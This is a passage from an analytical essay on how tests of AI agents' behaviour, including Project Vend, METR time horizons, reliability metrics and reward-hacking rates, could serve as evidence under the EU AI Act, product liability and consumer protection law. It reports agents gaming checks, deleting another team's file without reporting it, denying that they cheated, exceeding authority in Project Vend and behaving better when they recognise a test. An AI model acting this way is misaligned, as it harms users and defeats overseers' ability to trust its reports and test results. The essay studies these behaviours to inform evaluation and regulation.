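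None of these proposals is law, and the 2025 bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. A narrower California law has already taken effect. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself there by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The seller of the office assistant can still dispute whether the product was defective, what caused the damage and how much the customer was to blame.

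## What tests of an agent's behaviour can prove under these laws

The seller of the office assistant will mostly have to rely on tests to show that its product is accurate, robust or safe enough, and a claimant may use the same tests to show that it is not. Researchers and developers now publish several measures of how agents behave, but they did not design them around legal duties. The same result may therefore be strong evidence under one law and weak evidence under another.

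### A shop with one goal

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of an experiment that gave an agent a much clearer goal than most customers would. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small vending-machine shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers. Staff of Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, did the physical work.

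The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and let customers talk it into discounts. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, but the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models and gave the agent better records of its customers and costs. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic gives more credit to the procedures than to the second agent it had installed as chief executive, which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

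Judged by profit, the agent had more or less learned the job, but profit did not reflect several of its worst mistakes. In the first phase, it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. In the second, the two agents were ready to fix a January price for 400 pounds of onions and settle the difference in cash later, which a 1958 US law forbids. The shopkeeper agent also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

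Profit is close to accuracy in the AI Act's sense, because it measures how well the agent did the task it was given. The invented account is more like Air Canada's false statement about refunds, and a customer could lose money through it even in a month when the shop made a profit. The onion contract might also have been profitable. A test of this agent therefore needed limits that came from outside its goal. Staff also stopped the onion contract and the job offer, so the results describe the agent together with its supervisors. A seller could not use them as evidence of how the agent behaves unattended.

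### Time horizons

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long experts take on a range of tasks and estimate how a model's chance of success falls as that time rises. The horizon is the task length at which the chance falls to a chosen threshold, usually 50%.

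For METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

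This measure also comes closest to accuracy under the AI Act, since it concerns whether a system can do a job. But a model fails about half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and few employers would accept that failure rate from unattended software. The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

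METR's original method assumes that the chance of success, P, follows a smooth curve:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply the curve falls. GPT-5's two figures give a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, its horizon at 99% success would be roughly half a minute.

That last figure is a rough extrapolation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed the assumption behind the curve using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Possible errors in the human times also make the level of a horizon uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either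 direction, so a measured horizon of 10 hours could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

The trend in horizons is therefore firmer evidence than their level, but Article 15 of the AI Act concerns the level of a particular product. The trend still matters because the appropriate level depends on the state of the art. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so an assistant that matches the best agents in December 2026 may be well behind them when the high-risk duties begin a year later.

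Horizons are also weak evidence of how well a model does work without a checkable answer. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models some of its own real work, and none met its standard for employees. Choosing between job applicants is probably more like that work than like a programming task.

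### Reliability measured apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and define twelve metrics for them. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them. Removing those tasks raised the agents' accuracy significantly, so a poor score can result from errors in the test.

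Their measure of outcome consistency fills a gap in Article 15, which requires consistent performance without defining it. The testers run each task several times, take the share of successful runs, p, and average (2p − 1)² over all the tasks. Suppose the office assistant misses 20 of 100 suitable applicants. If it misses the same 20 in every run, each p is either 0 or 1 and the score is 1. If each of the 100 has an 80% chance of reaching the shortlist in every run, the score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. Recall is the same in both cases, so a provider would need to report this score beside its accuracy figures.

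Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy. They made tools fail, changed the format of data and reworded each instruction in five ways. Most models handled the technical faults well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. That weakness matters for Article 15(4), which covers inconsistencies arising from interaction with people, because every employer will describe a vacancy in its own way.

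Predictability concerns whether an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether that confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. No law in this area directly requires predictability, but it could help an employer comply with the GDPR, which requires every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data. If the assistant's confidence is reliably lower for wrong entries, the employer can have somebody check the low-confidence entries first. Recent models' stated confidence matches their overall accuracy more closely, but on the research tasks it had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures.

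The safety score is the most relevant to product liability because it depends on how much harm a failure does. It equals 1 minus the product of two numbers: the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those breaches, where a minor breach counts as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a minor breach in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a serious breach in 1% of tasks. A court would treat a misfiled folder very differently from a burst pipe, so it would need details of the individual failures as well as the score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average for a similar reason, since an average can hide rare catastrophes.

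Over the two years the models span, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved only slightly. Newer models may do better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores before they deploy an agent beyond a trial, with stricter limits for agents that act without human approval. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system.

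### How often agents cheat

An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user does not want. Tests for reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task but violates the task's purpose, address part of this problem. The security company Gray Swan began publishing such tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. The worst result was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

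In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent would have passed an accuracy test that measured only free space. Under the AI Act, the cheating rate fits best with the broad reading of robustness, which counts crossing a boundary as an error. In an American negligence case, the rate is evidence of a tendency that a careful company would look for.

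However, the average doesn't show how cheating is distributed across scenarios. A rate of 0.8% could mean that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs of every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem even with the safest model on the list. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but plausible values range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

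Judging whether an agent cheated is difficult too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human and AI reviewers can both be unreliable, so it plants detectable shortcuts in programming tasks to let software identify cheating automatically. Asking the agent is also unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

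Results for an agent working alone may not carry over to a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% of agents cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. An employer that has ten assistants share one record of their work therefore needs a test that runs all ten together with that shared record.

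### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose the seller runs its assistant 300 times and it never sends an unauthorised email. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 tasks |
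|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

The 1% in the second row is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A claimant would be misusing the figure if she told a jury that 300 passed tests show a 1% failure rate. The effect of this uncertainty depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the AI Act, the provider must show that its system is good enough, so the uncertainty left by a small test counts against it. An American claimant usually has to prove the defect, so the same test may help the seller by giving her no failure to cite.

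The calculation also assumes that the 300 runs are a fair sample of what customers will ask. If the seller ran 25 scenarios 12 times each, and the assistant fails in some kinds of situation and never in others, the seller has in effect only 25 observations. By the same formula, up to 11% of situations could still cause failures. Nobody can draw a fair sample from "any task", which is also why an overall accuracy figure depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks.

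Small failure rates matter much more on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never repairs an error, completes a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get 99.99% of steps right. If each of the seller's 300 clean runs tested only one step, the agent could still fail on nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks. The seller should therefore test whole tasks of the length it advertises.

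### A behaviour specification in place of the missing task

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition does not work for agents because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what demands an agent will face, or under what conditions it will operate. The same information is missing when a law judges an agent against its intended purpose.

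One proposal is to test an open-ended agent against a behaviour specification, a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave whatever the task. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Such a document would partly supply the reference that an open-ended agent otherwise lacks. Testers would turn its rules into cases and count how often the agent follows them, so that an alignment evaluation would serve as an accuracy test.

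*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides alignment into specifying how AI systems should act and making sure that they do, and argues that researchers have neglected law, which could help with both. It proposes designing systems to comply with legal rules from legitimate institutions, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide how systems reason, and using legal concepts as models for problems of trust and cooperation. It also calls for testing whether systems comply with the law in realistic settings.

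A specification for the office assistant might require it to use only the files a recruiter selects, ask before doing anything it cannot undo, and report any part of a job it did not finish. The seller could include these rules in its instructions and technical documentation, which help define intended purpose under the AI Act. The seller could then declare how often the assistant follows each rule, as it must declare other accuracy levels for a high-risk system.

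The rules would work equally well for recruitment and heating. An assistant that searched the mailbox for an applicant's family plans would clearly have broken the first rule.

However, an assistant can follow all of these rules without doing its job, since it breaks none of them if it does nothing and reports that the work is unfinished. The tester therefore has to record both compliance and task success for each run, and count only the runs in which the assistant succeeds without breaking a rule. In the same way, counting unauthorised emails as failures lowered the score for shortlists from 90% to 84%. This combined figure is the closest to accuracy in the AI Act's sense. Compliance alone fits better with robustness and the duty to manage risks, because it shows whether the agent stays within its limits.

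Some rules are also much easier to test than others. Two testers will usually agree whether the assistant asked before deleting a file, but they may disagree about whether it acted "considerately". Legal interpretation could help, since courts have long applied broad words such as "reasonable" by looking at a rule's purpose and at earlier decisions. A developer could publish worked examples that serve as precedents. It could also report how often independent testers agree, because a compliance rate of 95% is weak evidence if they often disagree.

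### When the developer writes its own yardstick

A developer could pass a compliance test by writing an easy specification. If its only rule were that the assistant must reply politely, the developer might report nearly perfect compliance.

Providers already have much of this power under the AI Act, because they define their systems' intended purpose and choose their own metrics. A specification would give them more, unless something outside their control set a minimum for its contents. The approach of Kolt, Caputo and colleagues suggests that the law could supply that minimum. The onion contract in Project Vend was unlawful whether or not Anthropic had a rule about onions, and no specification could have made the $10 wage legal. A tester could therefore check an agent against the relevant law as well as the developer's own rules.

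This answer is only partial because laws differ between countries and sometimes conflict, and some that matter most for agents, including Article 15, are too vague to supply test cases. A general specification also doesn't cover questions specific to a use, such as how many suitable applicants an assistant may miss. An accuracy standard or an authority would have to add requirements for these questions that the developer had not chosen.

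The other laws limit the damage a developer can do by writing a specification that is easy to meet. Whatever the specification says, a court applying the EU Product Liability Directive asks what safety the public is entitled to expect, and an applicant with a degree can use the GDPR to correct an entry that says they have none. It seems reasonable to let a specification count against a developer that breaks it, without treating compliance as proof that the agent is good enough. Developers would complain that this gives them a reason to promise little, but buyers and regulators would see how little a specification promises and could compare it with a competitor's.

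### When the model recognises the test

An agent may also behave better in a test than in real work. If a model behaves well only when it expects to be examined, it will look better in the test than it is. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its 2026 break-ins, however, recognising the test may have made the newer models look worse.

If the assistant recognises half of the 300 tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 150 are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and its highest plausible failure rate in real use doubles to about 2%. If it recognises all of them, the clean record puts no limit on how often it fails in real use. The seller cannot correct for this unless it knows how often the assistant recognises a test.

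Regulators have faced this problem with diesel cars. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its cars detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only then, and EU approval now includes measurements on the road. The equivalent for an agent would be to build tests from real customers' work, with their permission, and to check a random sample of its jobs after sale. If the agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of tests but in 2% of sampled jobs, the authority should rely on the 2% figure. The AI Act gives the authority a basis for requesting the sample results, because it requires accuracy to remain consistent throughout a system's life and requires providers to monitor their systems after sale.

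Checking samples of an agent's real work exposes private data and reveals some failures only after they have hurt someone. It therefore cannot replace testing before sale for actions such as turning off the heating in a frail person's home.

### How published figures bind the company that publishes them

A company that publishes a test result makes a claim about its product, and consumer protection law can hold it to that claim even where no law requires a particular level of accuracy.

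Workado, an American company, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content, because its model had been trained or fine-tuned only on academic writing. The FTC treated the 98% claim as false or unsupported, and therefore deceptive. Under the final order of August 2025, Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of such products only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them.

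The order sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could lawfully sell a detector that was right 53% of the time if it said so. But the case shows the risk of testing one kind of task and advertising for all of them. A seller that had tested its assistant only on invoices would need evidence from many other kinds of task to claim it was "99% reliable at any task".

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. In a settlement announced in September 2024, Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it had calculated them, or have an independent auditor do the assessment.

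That claim was ambitious. According to the table of clean runs, a company would need about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. At five minutes each, a clinician would need 25,000 hours to check them. A company can also lower its rate by narrowing its definition of "severe", so the duty to disclose definitions and methods may have been the most useful part of the settlement.

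A behaviour specification can bind its author in the same way if customers would read it as describing how the product behaves. "Our assistant asks before deleting anything" is a factual claim that a regulator can test, while it is much harder to show that "We aim to build considerate assistants" is false. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 rely mainly on its claims about safety, so courts may soon have to distinguish between these two kinds of statement.

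Companies could respond by publishing less. The AI Act partly prevents this for high-risk systems by requiring providers to declare the systems' accuracy, and Gray Swan publishes cheating rates regardless of developers' wishes. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal reports. Sellers of household assistants risk little under consumer protection law if they publish no figures, at least until customers start to expect them.

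### How test results show that a harm was foreseeable

A company's unpublished test results can matter even more in court. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that a reasonable company would have foreseen the kind of harm she suffered and taken a precaution against it. An internal report that the assistant sometimes turns off heating in winter is strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. If an engineer proposed a confirmation step in the same report, that helps show that a reasonable company would have added one.

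In the best-known American example, *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the jury heard evidence that cheap changes would have made it safer. The tests made the case worse for Ford because they showed that the company knew about the danger when it sold the car.

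American claimants can usually demand relevant internal documents before trial, and the new EU directive lets courts order disclosure once a claim is plausible. Suppose the seller's records show 20 wrongful deletions in 10,000 test runs. If the seller released the assistant unchanged, a claimant who lost her files could argue that the seller had accepted a known risk. If it instead added a confirmation step, repeated the test and found only 2 wrongful deletions, the records would be evidence that it took care. They would not necessarily defeat a strict liability claim, since the remaining failures could still make the product defective. But they would help against a claim for punitive damages, and a court weighing the design's risks against its benefits could consider the measured drop in deletions.

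A clean internal test can be weak evidence that a harm was unforeseeable. A seller with 50,000 customers who each give ten commands a day handles 500,000 commands daily. If it had tested only 300 commands and seen no failures, the results would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, or 5,000 failures a day. The company would therefore have little reason to expect no failures in use.

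Public results can also put a company on notice. Once Gray Swan has described an agent that deleted another team's file to free up space, a developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted such behaviour. The same evidence would weaken the EU's state-of-the-art defence, which depends on what anyone could have discovered. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, including 622 of destructive actions. Nobody has verified these reports, an AI model sorted them into categories, and there is no count of the tasks that went well, so they cannot provide a failure rate. But to show that a danger was known, a claimant needs only enough credible reports of failures like hers.

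This could tempt a company to test less. Ignorance is a poor defence to negligence, because a court can ask what reasonable testing would have found. But the claimant then has to reconstruct the missing evidence herself, perhaps by paying an expert to run the assistant thousands of times. A duty to test and keep the results, such as the AI Act's duty on providers of high-risk systems, can therefore help injured people even when it sets no pass mark.
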